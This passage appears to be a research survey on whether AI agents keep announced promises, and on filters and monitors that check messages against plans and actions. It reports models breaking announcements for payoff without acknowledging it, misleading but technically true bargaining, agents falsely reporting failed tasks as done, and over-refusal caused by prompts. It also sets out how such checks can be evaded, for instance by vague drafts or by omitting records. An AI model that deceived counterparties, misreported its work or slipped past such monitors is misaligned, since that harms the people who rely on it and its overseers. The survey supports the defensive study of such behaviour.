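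*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two properties that a statement of intention can have. It is self-committing if the speaker does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The purchasing agent's announcement is self-committing on Wednesday, when this supplier is the cheapest, but not on Thursday, after a better offer arrives. It was never self-signaling, because an agent that only wants a quote to show the rival would also want the supplier to believe it.

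Announcing a plan may still make an agent change its actions less often. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models play ten-round games in pairs, with or without a one-sentence message before each round. Agents changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Most of the drop came from two models that had been switching back and forth almost every round. For the other two, switching fell by 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points. This measure doesn't capture whether actions matched the messages, so an agent that announced cooperation and defected in all ten rounds would count as perfectly stable.

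### Broken announcements in six games

In a one-shot study reported in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues directly measured whether models' actions matched their announcements. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six games with groups of three, four and five players. They gave each model the rules, an action it had supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements, then asked what it would actually do. The other players existed only as numbers in the prompt. The researchers tested every distinct combination of announcements, sampled each decision five times and used the most common answer.

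| Game | Choice | Payoff | Announcements broken (groups of three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get $0; the others get $1 if anyone volunteers and lose $5 if nobody does | 35% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish minus an equal share of the bill | 50% |
| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | Going earns $10 if under half the group goes and loses $5 otherwise; staying home earns $0 | 70% |
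| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, unless the total exceeds three per player and all get nothing | 68% |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | Tokens kept, plus an equal share of 1.5 times all contributions | 56% |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | $3 times the group's lowest effort, minus $2 times one's own | 61% |

The overall average was 56.6%, with models ranging from 29.4% (Qwen3-30B) to 68.2% (Gemini 3 Flash). Group size made almost no difference.

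Shi and colleagues sorted the deviations by their effect on the model's own payoff and on the group, assuming everyone else did what they had announced. The last column below shows how often models made each kind of deviation when it was possible, so the rates don't add up to 100%.

| Kind of deviation | Own payoff | Group | Rate when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse off | 72.9% |
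| Selfish | Rises | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better off | 19.3% |

Many of the win-win deviations are hard to object to. In one fishing scenario, the model has announced a catch of 2 and the two others have announced 4 each, which makes 10 fish when the lake can sustain only 9. If the model catches 1 instead, it saves the lake and earns more itself. Some of the sabotage may be failed free-riding, as when a player backs out of volunteering, not knowing that nobody else has offered.

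The average rate also depends on how the researchers assigned the announcements. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player who cares only about money always orders the expensive dish. Half of the assigned announcements were for the cheap dish, so this player would break 50% of them. In Public Goods, the same player always contributes nothing, which breaks five announcements in six, or 83%. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke 50% and 83% in these two games at every group size. They acted as if the announcement didn't matter, as the babbling equilibrium predicts. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in Public Goods, so the 83% rate isn't inevitable in that game.

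The prompt probably pushed models in that direction. It gave them the goal of maximizing their final payout, and breaking an announcement carried no penalty. The study is better evidence of what models do under such instructions than of how much they value a promise in general. It is still relevant to a purchasing agent instructed to minimize costs.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations for 20,428 broken announcements on a five-point scale, to see whether they acknowledged the change. About half got the lowest score, for not mentioning the announcement at all, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. By these counts, most broken announcements went unacknowledged in only four of the nine models, although the paper's abstract describes promise-breaking without verbalized awareness as the pattern for most of them. More than 80% of the deviations by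 GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano got the lowest score, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3-235B.

A model may also know that it is breaking its word and not mention it, especially when the prompt asks for brief reasoning. The explanations didn't always fit the choices, either. In one example, Qwen3-30B explained that catching any fish would violate its promise to catch none, yet the recorded catch was 5. (The recorded choice was a vote over five samples, which might explain the mismatch.)

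### Whose promises were they?

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably break its own as well, but this doesn't clearly follow, because a model that plans to contribute nothing could announce that and be consistent. When agents wrote their own announcements in the later repeated games, they found that the same model ranged from complete honesty to near-total deviation depending on the game.

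Under Searle's conditions, an assigned announcement isn't the model's promise, because the model neither spoke nor intended to take on an obligation. The announcement also breaks Burgess's rule that an agent can promise only on its own behalf.

Still, when the purchasing agent resumes work on Friday, it learns what it told the supplier by reading its prompt, much as the tested models learned what they had "announced". At least one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the announcement as its own. It explained that it had announced a catch of 0 "to encourage others to catch more", although the researchers had made that announcement. The supplier bought materials because of a message from the company's agent, so it hardly matters to the supplier which component wrote it.

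The assigned announcements also resemble a setup in which a developer splits an agent into parts. If a planner writes the intent record and a different model carries it out, the second model receives a declaration it didn't make, along with instructions to get the best result. GPT-5 was in that position in Public Goods, and it disregarded the declaration whenever doing so increased its payoff.

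## Checking a message against the plan before it is sent

An agent can write an accurate intent record and then misreport it in its next message. Cicero's dialogue model received the plan as input, but about 7% of its unfiltered messages conflicted with that plan. A message filter compares each draft with the record and blocks or rewrites the draft if the two don't match.

### Cicero's correspondence filter

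Cicero's filter used a model that predicts orders from dialogue, rather than searching the text for contradictions. For each draft message, it calculated the probability of Cicero's intended move with and without the draft added to the end of the conversation. Cicero discarded any draft that lowered this probability by more than 0.005.

Suppose Cicero plays Germany and plans to move an army from Munich to Burgundy, and the model assigns this move a 40% probability. A draft message assuring France that Burgundy will stay empty might lower the probability to 10%, because most players who write that don't attack. The filter would reject this draft. A question about Belgium would leave the probability near 40%, so it would pass.

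This method can detect hints as well as explicit denials, but it depends on how well the model predicts human play. It also tested only Cicero's own move for the current turn, so it did not cover promises about the next game year.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested the filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Expert annotators had found only 20 messages that conflicted with the intent. The filter blocked 13 of these (65%) and about 238 of the other messages (24%), so roughly one blocked message in twenty was a real mismatch. The team chose the 0.005 threshold using the same messages, so the filter may do worse on new ones. With only 20 mismatches, one more miss would lower the recall by five percentage points.

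In live games, the filter discarded 19% of drafts. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed five games that Cicero played against itself concluded that most of the blocked messages weren't clearly inconsistent. The expert still thought the conversations were better without the blocked messages, because those that weren't clearly inconsistent were mostly bad dialogue or "generic waffle". Over-blocking did little harm because Cicero's dialogue model could write another draft.

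### The value filter

Cicero's honest messages could reveal an attack to its victim, so Meta's team added a filter for messages likely to hurt Cicero's score. Cicero wrote eight drafts. For each one, it predicted how the recipient would play after reading it and calculated its own expected score if it made its intended move. If the expected scores of the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.007 points (about 5% of an average player's score) or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero dropped the three worst drafts and chose at random among the other five. The team set these limits so that the filter would remove drafts about 15% of the time.

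In 127 scenarios, Bakhtin and colleagues had experts compare a message that the filter accepted with one it rejected. When the experts had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. They were judging which message was better for Cicero's game, so the result does not measure honesty.

Because the calculation keeps Cicero's move fixed, a draft can gain or lose value only by changing what the recipient does. If Cicero is about to attack, a draft that warns the victim loses value because the victim will defend, while a draft about something else loses none. The filter therefore favors keeping an attack quiet, but it can favor telling an ally about a move so that the ally can support it.

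A convincing lie would also score well on value, but the correspondence filter is likely to reject it. Together, the filters tend to remove drafts that either deny an attack or reveal it, leaving drafts that don't mention it. Cicero's question to Russia about the army in Norway, which left out the fleet, is the sort of message that could pass both.

### Checking promises in ordinary language

Cicero's prediction model learned from thousands of games in which Meta's team could see what players wrote and what they then did. Developers of a purchasing agent are unlikely to have comparable data on emails and orders. They can instead use a language model to take each draft apart:

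1. Extract every promise in the draft.
2. Match each promise to an entry in the intent record.
3. Judge whether the record supports the promise.
4. Send, block or rewrite the draft.

Suppose the purchasing agent drafts a message that it will order 500 units on Friday, pay within ten days, and treat the supplier's next bid fairly.

| Promise | Matching entry in the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order 500 units on Friday | The same order, but only if the supplier confirms the price by Thursday | Add the condition |
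| Pay within ten days | None | Remove it, or ask the company |
| Treat the next bid fairly | None | A person has to judge |

Matching is easiest when a promise corresponds to a particular tool call. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) defines each of its test commitments by the promised call and its arguments, so a program could distinguish an order for 500 units from one for 300. *GenCoord* (2026), a system for cooperating Minecraft agents, parses each message and checks its identities, skills, arguments, destinations and dependencies before acting on it. Minecraft agents have a fixed set of skills, so this case is closer to Diplomacy than to business email. In a case study of a procurement agent, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) finds that software can easily enforce human approval for purchases above €5,000, but that "fair and contestable" is too open-ended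 to check automatically.

The third step must check that every course of action the record allows would keep the promise, which is a stricter test than checking whether the draft contradicts the record. An unconditional promise of 500 units fails because it omits the price condition. The promise to pay within ten days also fails, even if the company's accounts department always pays on time, so the stricter test blocks more harmless messages.

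A check that can rewrite a message is more flexible than one that can only block it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites a computer security result that a monitor able to suppress and reinsert a program's actions can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. It also points out that an agent's monitor may misjudge an irreversible action, such as sending an email. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) uses checks that pass a tool call, block it, or return corrective feedback so that the agent can try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the check blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. The same procedure would work for messages.

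Developers also have to decide when to run the check. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) runs its safety check once, just before the agent's reply, because checking after every tool call would slow the conversation. But a purchasing agent probably emails its supplier through a tool call, so its check would also have to run before that call.

### A checker for promises the agent cannot keep

Tang and colleagues built a working version of much of this procedure to find empty promises. Their checker compares promises with the agent's tools and tool calls, not with a plan.

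A language model called the detector reads the user's message and the agent's whole turn. It copies out each promise and notes who is to act, what will trigger the action and which abilities the action requires. The detector isn't told which tools the agent has, so this can't influence what it counts as a promise.

Fixed rules then determine whether the agent could keep each promise. "I'll remind you tomorrow" requires a scheduler, for example, and "a colleague will call you" requires a way to pass work to people. If the agent has the right tool, the rules check whether it called that tool in the same turn. A language model decides a case only when the rules don't cover it or the detector's result was uncertain.

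Another language model, the response judge, answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, including whether it declines the request and whether it claims an action that no tool call carried out. A program combines these answers and the results for each promise into a single label. A reply fails if it contains an empty promise, a false report that an action was done, or a feasible promise without the necessary tool call.

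To test the checker, two people labeled 300 replies, including 100 that both of them labeled. They agreed almost perfectly on those 100 (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The checker agreed with them less, at 0.70. It flagged 92% of the replies they labeled as failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. Its most common error was mistaking a refusal or a clarifying question for an empty promise.

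The benchmark consists of 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request for a reminder to pay the rent tomorrow morning. Four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies when they had no tools and no information about when they would run again. If every disputed case counts as a success, the rate is still at least 31.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it openly declined the requests. (It was also the model behind the checker, so it was judging its own replies.)

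Giving the open models a scheduler lowered their failure rate to 14.8%. Tang and colleagues then tried three fixes. The simplest adds a few facts to the prompt, such as "You run only when the user sends a message." A "capability card" adds instructions to call the right tool now or admit that the agent can't do the task. The third fix runs the checker on each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any reply that fails. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Over-refusal is the share of feasible requests that the agent declines.

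| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Detect and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

When the agent had a scheduler, the capability card more than doubled over-refusal from a baseline of 6.9%. The models declined to set reminders they could have set. Rewriting raised over-refusal much less with a scheduler, but raised it by 5.0 points when the agent had a memory tool instead.

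The figures for rewriting probably overstate its benefit somewhat, because the same checker triggered the rewrites and scored the results. Rewriting also leaves the agent's tool calls unchanged. If the agent promised a reminder and never set it, the user learns from the rewritten message that no reminder is coming, but still doesn't get one.

This checker would miss the lies that worry the supplier. Suppose the purchasing agent has a scheduler and writes that it will order 500 units on Friday, but plans to order nothing. The promise is feasible, and if the agent schedules any task in that turn, the checker counts the promise as backed by a tool call. The task could even be to ask a rival for a quote, because the checker doesn't compare the call's arguments with the promise. A developer could catch this by keeping the detector and replacing the feasibility rules with a comparison against the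 intent record, but only if the agent had recorded its real plan.

### What a 65% filter lets through

As an illustration, suppose a purchasing agent writes 2,000 drafts, 100 of which conflict with its record, and its filter performs as well as Cicero's did in the test. (There is no particular reason to expect the same rates for business email.)

| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the record | 65 | 35 | 100 |
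| Matches the record | 456 | 1,444 | 1,900 |
| All drafts | 521 | 1,479 | 2,000 |

The filter roughly halves the share of conflicting messages, from 5% of drafts to 2.4% of sent messages. If the agent rewrites each blocked draft until a version passes, it sends 2,000 messages, of which about 47 conflict with the record.

Retries are riskier if the agent keeps rewording the same false promise. If each version independently has a 35% chance of passing the check, there is a 73% chance that at least one of three versions passes. That is a good reason to limit retries and then alert a person, as *GuardianAgentBench* does.

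But only one blocked draft in eight would have a real conflict, and with so many false alarms, the person who receives the alerts may soon start approving everything. Blocking is also more harmful for a purchasing agent than it was for Cicero. If the filter holds back a correct confirmation until Friday, the supplier may sell the materials to somebody else.

When real conflicts are rare, a larger share of the checker's flags are false alarms. Tang and colleagues' checker was right about 69% of the failures it flagged in a sample chosen to include many likely failures. When they ran it on ordinary chat logs from 2023 and 2024, a human check confirmed only 7 of the 49 empty promises it flagged. Most of the others were in text that the user had asked for, such as a story or an email, or described what the model was about to do in the same reply. A purchasing agent that drafts letters for its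 manager would trigger the same kind of false alarm.

### Vague messages and omissions

A vague draft, such as one that mentions "a sizeable order soon", nearly always passes a filter. A system that redrafts until something passes could therefore end up sending vaguer messages. Bakhtin and colleagues had the same concern about another set of Cicero's filters, 16 classifiers that screened out nonsense, because a bland message such as "ok" is unlikely to contain a mistake.

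The Cicero team found little evidence that filtering favored short, vague messages. Its classifiers reduced the median message length by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. An alternative filter, which rejected messages containing improbable words, did make the surviving messages shorter and less specific when the team set it to catch most of the nonsense. Cicero also had a rule against sending a very short message at the start of a conversation or straight after another short one, and this rule removed 10% of drafts in a sample. The only evidence about the correspondence filter is the expert's comment about "generic waffle", which suggests that the filter removed some vague messages rather than favoring them.

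These results may not carry over to an agent with a reason to be vague. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries and used GPT-5.2 to rate their honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), where 1 means misleading but technically true. When one side knew both price limits, its average rating was between 1.01 and 1.26 for all five models tested. In one case, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a "fair price". GPT-5.2 seldom found outright lies, although a second judge found them more often. A filter that looks for broken promises would have nothing to extract from most such messages, although these agents were not trying to evade one.

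People also become less precise when they want to persuade. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) ran experiments in which senders could report an estimate in numbers or in words. Giving senders an incentive to persuade made them 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words.

A vague message may do less harm than a false promise because the recipient can see that it is vague. A supplier that reads "a sizeable order soon" can ask how many units and by when, and wait for an answer before buying materials. But Thaler and colleagues found that vague messages persuaded the recipients in their experiments, so we can't assume that people discount vague language enough.

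Vagueness can also be useful. *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) cites theoretical work in which ambiguous language improves outcomes by easing a conflict of interest. An agent that hasn't settled on an exact quantity should say "around 500", since an exact number would misstate its plan. A filter that penalized all imprecision would push agents toward promises they might not keep.

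A more targeted remedy is to require details only where the recipient will rely on them. If the record contains an order for 500 units on Friday, a program can check that any message announcing the order includes the quantity, the date and the conditions.

Omissions are harder to fix. The stricter test catches an omitted condition because the condition affects whether the agent will keep its promise. It doesn't catch the omission of a plan to drop the supplier next week, since Friday's order will still arrive. To catch that, the filter would have to search the record for entries the supplier would want to know about and check whether the message discloses them. But the supplier would also want to know about the $12 maximum price, which the company has good reason to keep private. Someone therefore has to decide what the supplier is entitled to know before a filter can check for omissions.

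## Comparing promises with the actions taken

A message filter runs before the purchasing agent acts, so it can't detect whether the agent orders anything on Friday. A plan-action monitor can detect this because it compares the agent's messages or intent record with its later actions.

Suppose an agent promises to order 500 units on Friday if the supplier confirms the price by Thursday. The monitor first extracts the promise, including the quantity, date and condition. It then looks for the agent's action, usually in a log of tool calls or the supplier's ordering system, and checks whether it matches the promise. If there is no order yet, the monitor has to wait until the end of Friday to decide. Someone then has to work out what a mismatch means. The agent may have broken its word, or the supplier may have failed to confirm the price, released the agent from the promise, or had a website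 that was down all day.

Checking the order against the intent record as well narrows down the cause. If the record still contains an order for 500 units and none arrived, something went wrong when the agent carried out its plan. If the record now contains "order nothing", either the filter passed a false message on Wednesday or the agent revised its plan afterwards, perhaps for a good reason.

### Broken commitments in Diplomacy

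Diplomacy is well suited to this kind of monitoring because every turn ends with a complete list of orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues use a simple formula. If a player tells another that it will make the move a, and A is the set of orders it finally submits, then

BC(a, A) = 1 if a ∉ A, and 0 otherwise

where 1 means a broken commitment. Agreeing to a move that the other player proposes counts as committing to it. The formula is a test of fidelity, since A keeps the promise only if it includes a. It has no term for conditions or for release by the other player.

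To find promises in ordinary English, the researchers trained a parser that converts messages into a formal notation of who does what. They applied it to 24 games with 69 human participants, two to four in each game, while copies of Cicero played the remaining powers. The humans knew that some opponents were bots. They labeled each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie.

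Experts then checked a sample of 4,792 messages:

| | Experts saw a lie | Experts saw no lie |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raised an alarm | 20 | 19 |
| Detector raised no alarm | 8 | 4,745 |

Of the detector's 39 alarms, 20 were right, a precision of 51%. It found 20 of the 28 real cases, a recall of 71%. At these rates, about 12,300 messages would produce 100 alarms, about 51 right and 49 wrong, and the detector would miss about 20 real cases. Because the sample contains so few alarms, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

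Overall accuracy would hide this problem. The detector classified 99.4% of the sample correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have done equally well. If a marketplace suspended agents after a single alarm, about half of the suspensions would be mistakes. The detector is much more useful for choosing which messages a person should read. Reading only the 39 flagged messages out of 4,792 would turn up 20 of the 28 cases.

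Many false alarms came from the parser. In one game, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if forced out of Serbia. The parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia, so the detector wrongly flagged Italy for breaking it. The parser also sometimes produced a move that nobody had mentioned when it processed short replies such as "Sure". The detector looked back only one message, so it could miss agreements that players reached over a longer conversation. It also missed lies about relationships. For example, when a human playing Italy falsely accepted an alliance with Turkey, the message named no move to compare with Italy's orders.

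The detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans (53 of 6,960), 1.5% of humans' messages to each other (35 of 2,276) and 1.2% of humans' messages to Cicero. False alarms inflate all three figures but probably don't explain the gap between Cicero and humans. In the experts' sample, the detector wrongly flagged 0.4% of the messages in which the experts saw no lie. If that rate is the same for every sender, about 28 of Cicero's 53 flagged messages are false alarms, compared with 9 of the 35 between humans. Correcting for false alarms and misses would then widen the gap, to roughly 0.5% for Cicero and 1.6% for messages between humans.

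The players had the opposite impression. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, against 7.1% of the messages from other humans. But they were poor judges of honesty, since only five of the 162 human messages they marked as lies were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies. Players also became good at identifying the bots during a game, so a general distrust of machines may account for part of the difference. A supplier's sense of whether an agent is honest may be similarly unreliable.

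A broken promise reveals little about intent, as the senders' own labels show. In one game, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labeled its message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Experts classified 16 messages as lies in a sample of 1,611 by human players, but the senders had marked only 3 of those 16 as lies. The senders had also marked 72 messages as lies that the experts had not. Senders may have dishonestly labeled some of the 13 messages that only the experts classified as lies, but the pattern would be the same if they had been sincere and later changed their minds.

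### Counting by message and by promise

General-purpose models appear to be far worse than Cicero at keeping promises. In the Diplomacy games that Duffy and colleagues ran, the average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% to 51.2%, depending on the model. The two studies use different denominators, so their figures don't show that these models are fifty times less reliable than Cicero.

Wongkamjan and colleagues divide by all messages, including greetings, questions and complaints, which contain no promise to break. Duffy and colleagues divide by promises. The two rates are related:

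broken promises per message = promises per message × share of promises broken

If a purchasing agent makes four promises in 200 messages and breaks two of them, its rate of broken promises is 1% per message and 50% per promise. Converting Cicero's 0.76% per message to a per-promise rate would require knowing how many of its messages contained a promise that the detector could check. If one message in 50 did, Cicero broke 38% of its promises, about the same as the best of the general models. If one in five did, it broke 3.8%.

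The two studies also count different things as promises. Wongkamjan and colleagues require a promise to name a specific move. Duffy and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4o as judges. The first was told to include implicit agreements, such as "Let's..." and "We should...", and general statements about future cooperation. When it found several possible promises, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about. The second judge compared that promise with the next set of orders and counted a failure to act as a breach, so a promise about a later turn could be counted as broken before it was due.

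The judges in the reliability check agreed on 84% of messages, but they would have agreed on about 68% by chance, so the kappa is only 0.5. All the judges were GPT-4o, run at three randomness settings, so the check measured how consistently GPT-4o judges and would not detect a mistake that it makes every time.

The table shows the share of each type of promise that each model broke. These results are more informative than the averages.

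| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defend or not attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support another unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that would limit their strategic freedom. Some of this pattern probably has a simpler explanation. A player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but must write one particular order correctly to keep a promise of support.

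A model's average thus depends partly on which promises it makes. Nearly half of Kimi K2's promises were to join an attack, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi K2's average would have been about 48% instead of 51%, so the mix explains only a small part of the gap between the two models. Most of the gap comes from promises not to attack or interfere, which Kimi K2 broke more than twice as often as Gemini. An agent could still improve its score by promising mostly to do nothing, so a monitor should report promises to act and promises to refrain separately.

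### Reading the decision from a tag

Most of an apparent mismatch between what an agent says and what it does can come from misreading what it said. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other and checked whether each model took the action it had just chosen. The models reasoned in prose, wrote a line such as "DECISION: call", and then gave their action in a fixed format that the simulator could execute.

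Wang used two programs to extract the stated decision. One searched the prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. The other read the decision line.

| Model | Mismatch, from prose | Mismatch, from the tag | Replies with a readable tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Not measurable | 1.4% | 62% |

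The first program made errors because players mention options they reject. If a model considered calling but concluded that raising was stronger, its reply named both actions, and the program often picked the wrong one. The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's replies. A language model would presumably interpret the replies better than a phrase search, so other monitors won't necessarily make errors this large. But Wang's result is a good reason to treat any mismatch rate from free text as an upper estimate until someone has checked a sample by hand.

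This is another reason to use typed fields in an intent record. The monitor also needs a rule for missing records. DeepSeek-Reasoner ended its turn without a readable tag in 38% of cases, and Wang's rate excludes those cases. If the monitor treated a missing record as a match, an agent could avoid the check by not writing a record.

The low mismatch rates don't show that a record will predict behavior two days later. The poker models wrote the tag and the action in the same reply, so nothing could happen between the two, and no opponent relied on the tag. By contrast, the models that Shi and colleagues tested broke more than half of their assigned announcements.

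In another version of the game, Wang also had the models write down their estimated chance of winning, the share of the pot they would have to pay, and a rule for choosing between actions before giving their decision. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the share it would have to pay at 16.7%, and restated a rule under which it should raise. It then decided to call, saying the hand was only marginally strong. Such contradictions occurred in 11.3% of Haiku's decisions and 3.1% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. In nearly all of Haiku's, the decision was more cautious than the rule required. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved its contradictions.

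A purchasing agent could make a decision that contradicts its own rule. Its record might contain a rule to order at any price up to $12 and a confirmed price of $11.50, followed by a decision to wait. A monitor that compares only the decision with the action would find no mismatch if the agent then places no order. If the rule and the price are typed fields, a program can recompute the decision and catch the contradiction.

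### Checking for drift during the task

A monitor that reports on Saturday is too late to help a supplier that has already bought materials. Some systems instead compare each step with the plan as the agent works.

In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly agents depart from written guidance. After an agent failed a customer-service task, they gave it a diagnosis with instructions about what to do differently and let it try again. In 99% of 173 runs, the agent complied right after receiving the instructions. By the fifth tool call, the share of runs without any violation had fallen to 71%, and by the thirteenth it was below half. An intent record that is only placed in the prompt may lose its influence in a similar way.

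AgentTether monitors the new attempt for this drift. It converts the active intent (the task plus the guidance) and the current action into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the distance between them. The distance that triggers a check depends on the risk. It is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.50 for ordinary ones, and 0.55 for requests for information. A language model then confirms the high-risk cases.

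The system smooths the distances to avoid reacting to one exploratory step, giving the newest distance a weight of 0.3. If the smoothed value is 0.30 and the next step has a distance of 0.90, the new value is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.48, just under the ordinary threshold. A second step at 0.90 would raise it to about 0.61 and trigger the check.

Other checks look for repeated identical tool calls, unexpected destructive actions, and required actions the agent hasn't taken yet. When AgentTether intervenes, it adds a correction to a tool's output or inserts a message that looks as if it came from the user, but it doesn't block anything. It spaces out its corrections and mostly stops once the agent has done everything the guidance requires.

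With Qwen3.7-max as the agent, these interventions raised the share of failed tasks repaired from 60% to 69%. Retrying up to three times repaired 43%. The benefit came almost entirely from the banking tasks, which are the longest. Of these, 13 succeeded only with the interventions and 3 only without them. AgentTether intervened about 11 times per task in the first group and 29 times in the second. Zhao and colleagues think repeated warnings around a necessary action can make the agent keep replanning instead of taking it.

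AgentTether compares actions with a task, not with promises to other people, so a developer would have to add the agent's outgoing promises to the active intent. The embedding check probably wouldn't help much with exact terms, because "order 500 units" and "order 300 units" have nearly the same embedding. The check for missing actions is closer to what the supplier needs, because it could remind the agent on Friday afternoon that it hasn't placed the order, while there is still time to do so.

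### Enforcing a verified plan

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses exact rules instead of similarity scores and blocks actions that break the rules. People first translate a company's policies into logical formulas with a language model's help. For an airline, one formula requires the agent, before it cancels a reservation, to check that the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip.

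The agent then writes its plan as a kind of flowchart in a small programming language. Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the flowchart follows the rules, that each tool call has valid inputs, and that the plan can't get stuck. If the proof fails, the planner gets the error and tries again, up to eight times.

During the task, a component called SpecMonitor adds each proposed tool call to a copy of the log and checks whether the extended log would break a rule. If so, it blocks the call, and the agent consults the plan for an alternative.

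Soteria's default mode lets the agent depart from the plan as long as it follows the rules. Suppose a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another, and the agent tries the lookup just before the cancellation. The default mode allows this because a lookup breaks no rule, while the strict mode blocks it because the plan has no lookup at that point. In the default mode, a promise to a supplier would therefore bind the agent only if someone had made it a rule, for example that any order to this supplier on Friday must be for 500 units.

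Across 207 tasks and four models, He and colleagues recorded no rule violations with Soteria, while the best alternative in any comparison avoided violations in 93% of tasks. This is unsurprising, since SpecMonitor blocks violations of the same rules that the evaluation counts. Their tests without SpecMonitor are more informative. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%, even though both worked from plans that had gone through the verifier. GPT-5.4-mini did not always follow a good plan. In the full system, 65 of its 68 plans passed verification, so faulty plans can't account for most of its violations.

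Blocking an agent's actions can't make it place an order, but a plan can make it more likely to act. On the retail tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 without guardrails often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, but in all of them when Soteria's plan showed which change to make and when. Soteria also checks at the end of a task for required actions that the agent hasn't taken. For an order due by Friday, this check would have to run before the deadline.

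The rules can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On a set of long office and file-handling tasks, Opus completed 30.2% without guardrails and 18.6% with Soteria, although most of the unguarded completions involved a violation. Writing the rules took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks, which needed 24 to 41 formulas each. That effort is reasonable for an airline's cancellation policy, which applies to every customer, but not for a promise that an agent makes once in an email. For such promises, developers would need a template that automatically turns the typed fields of an intent record into a rule.

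### When the tools change the action

An agent's action can also differ from its promise even if the agent was sincere, kept to its plan and issued the right tool call. The call passes through several programs before anything runs, and any of them can alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines intent-execution correspondence as a match between the action executed and the action the agent's call describes. It treats the call itself as the intent, so a wrong call that runs exactly as written still counts as correspondence.

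One study replaced the program that receives an agent's command with one that only reports the text it receives. It then compared this text with the agent's original call, using the original program's rules for reading commands, because two different texts can mean the same thing. The study applied this method to 47,828 commands that Claude Code and Codex had run on Windows in ordinary work sessions.

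Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. The most common change merged pairs of backslashes, and in 81% of those cases the wrong command ran without an error message. The problem depends on how the software launches a command. On Linux, the same tool altered none of the tested commands.

In one experiment, 13 models had to save changes to a program with a description that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the description came through as intended in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported success anyway. Across a larger set of tasks designed to trigger the same problem, agents reported 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. A monitor that relies on the agent's own report would have recorded all of these runs as kept promises.

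A monitor that reads only the tool calls would make the same mistake, because the calls were correct. One that checks only the outcome would detect the failure but might attribute it to the agent. Yang and colleagues compared human labels for 102 failed commands with those of a language model that had read the whole record of each run. The human labels attributed 56 of the failures to the path, whereas the model's labels attributed 97 to the agent. The record contained each call and its result, but not what the programs in between had received.

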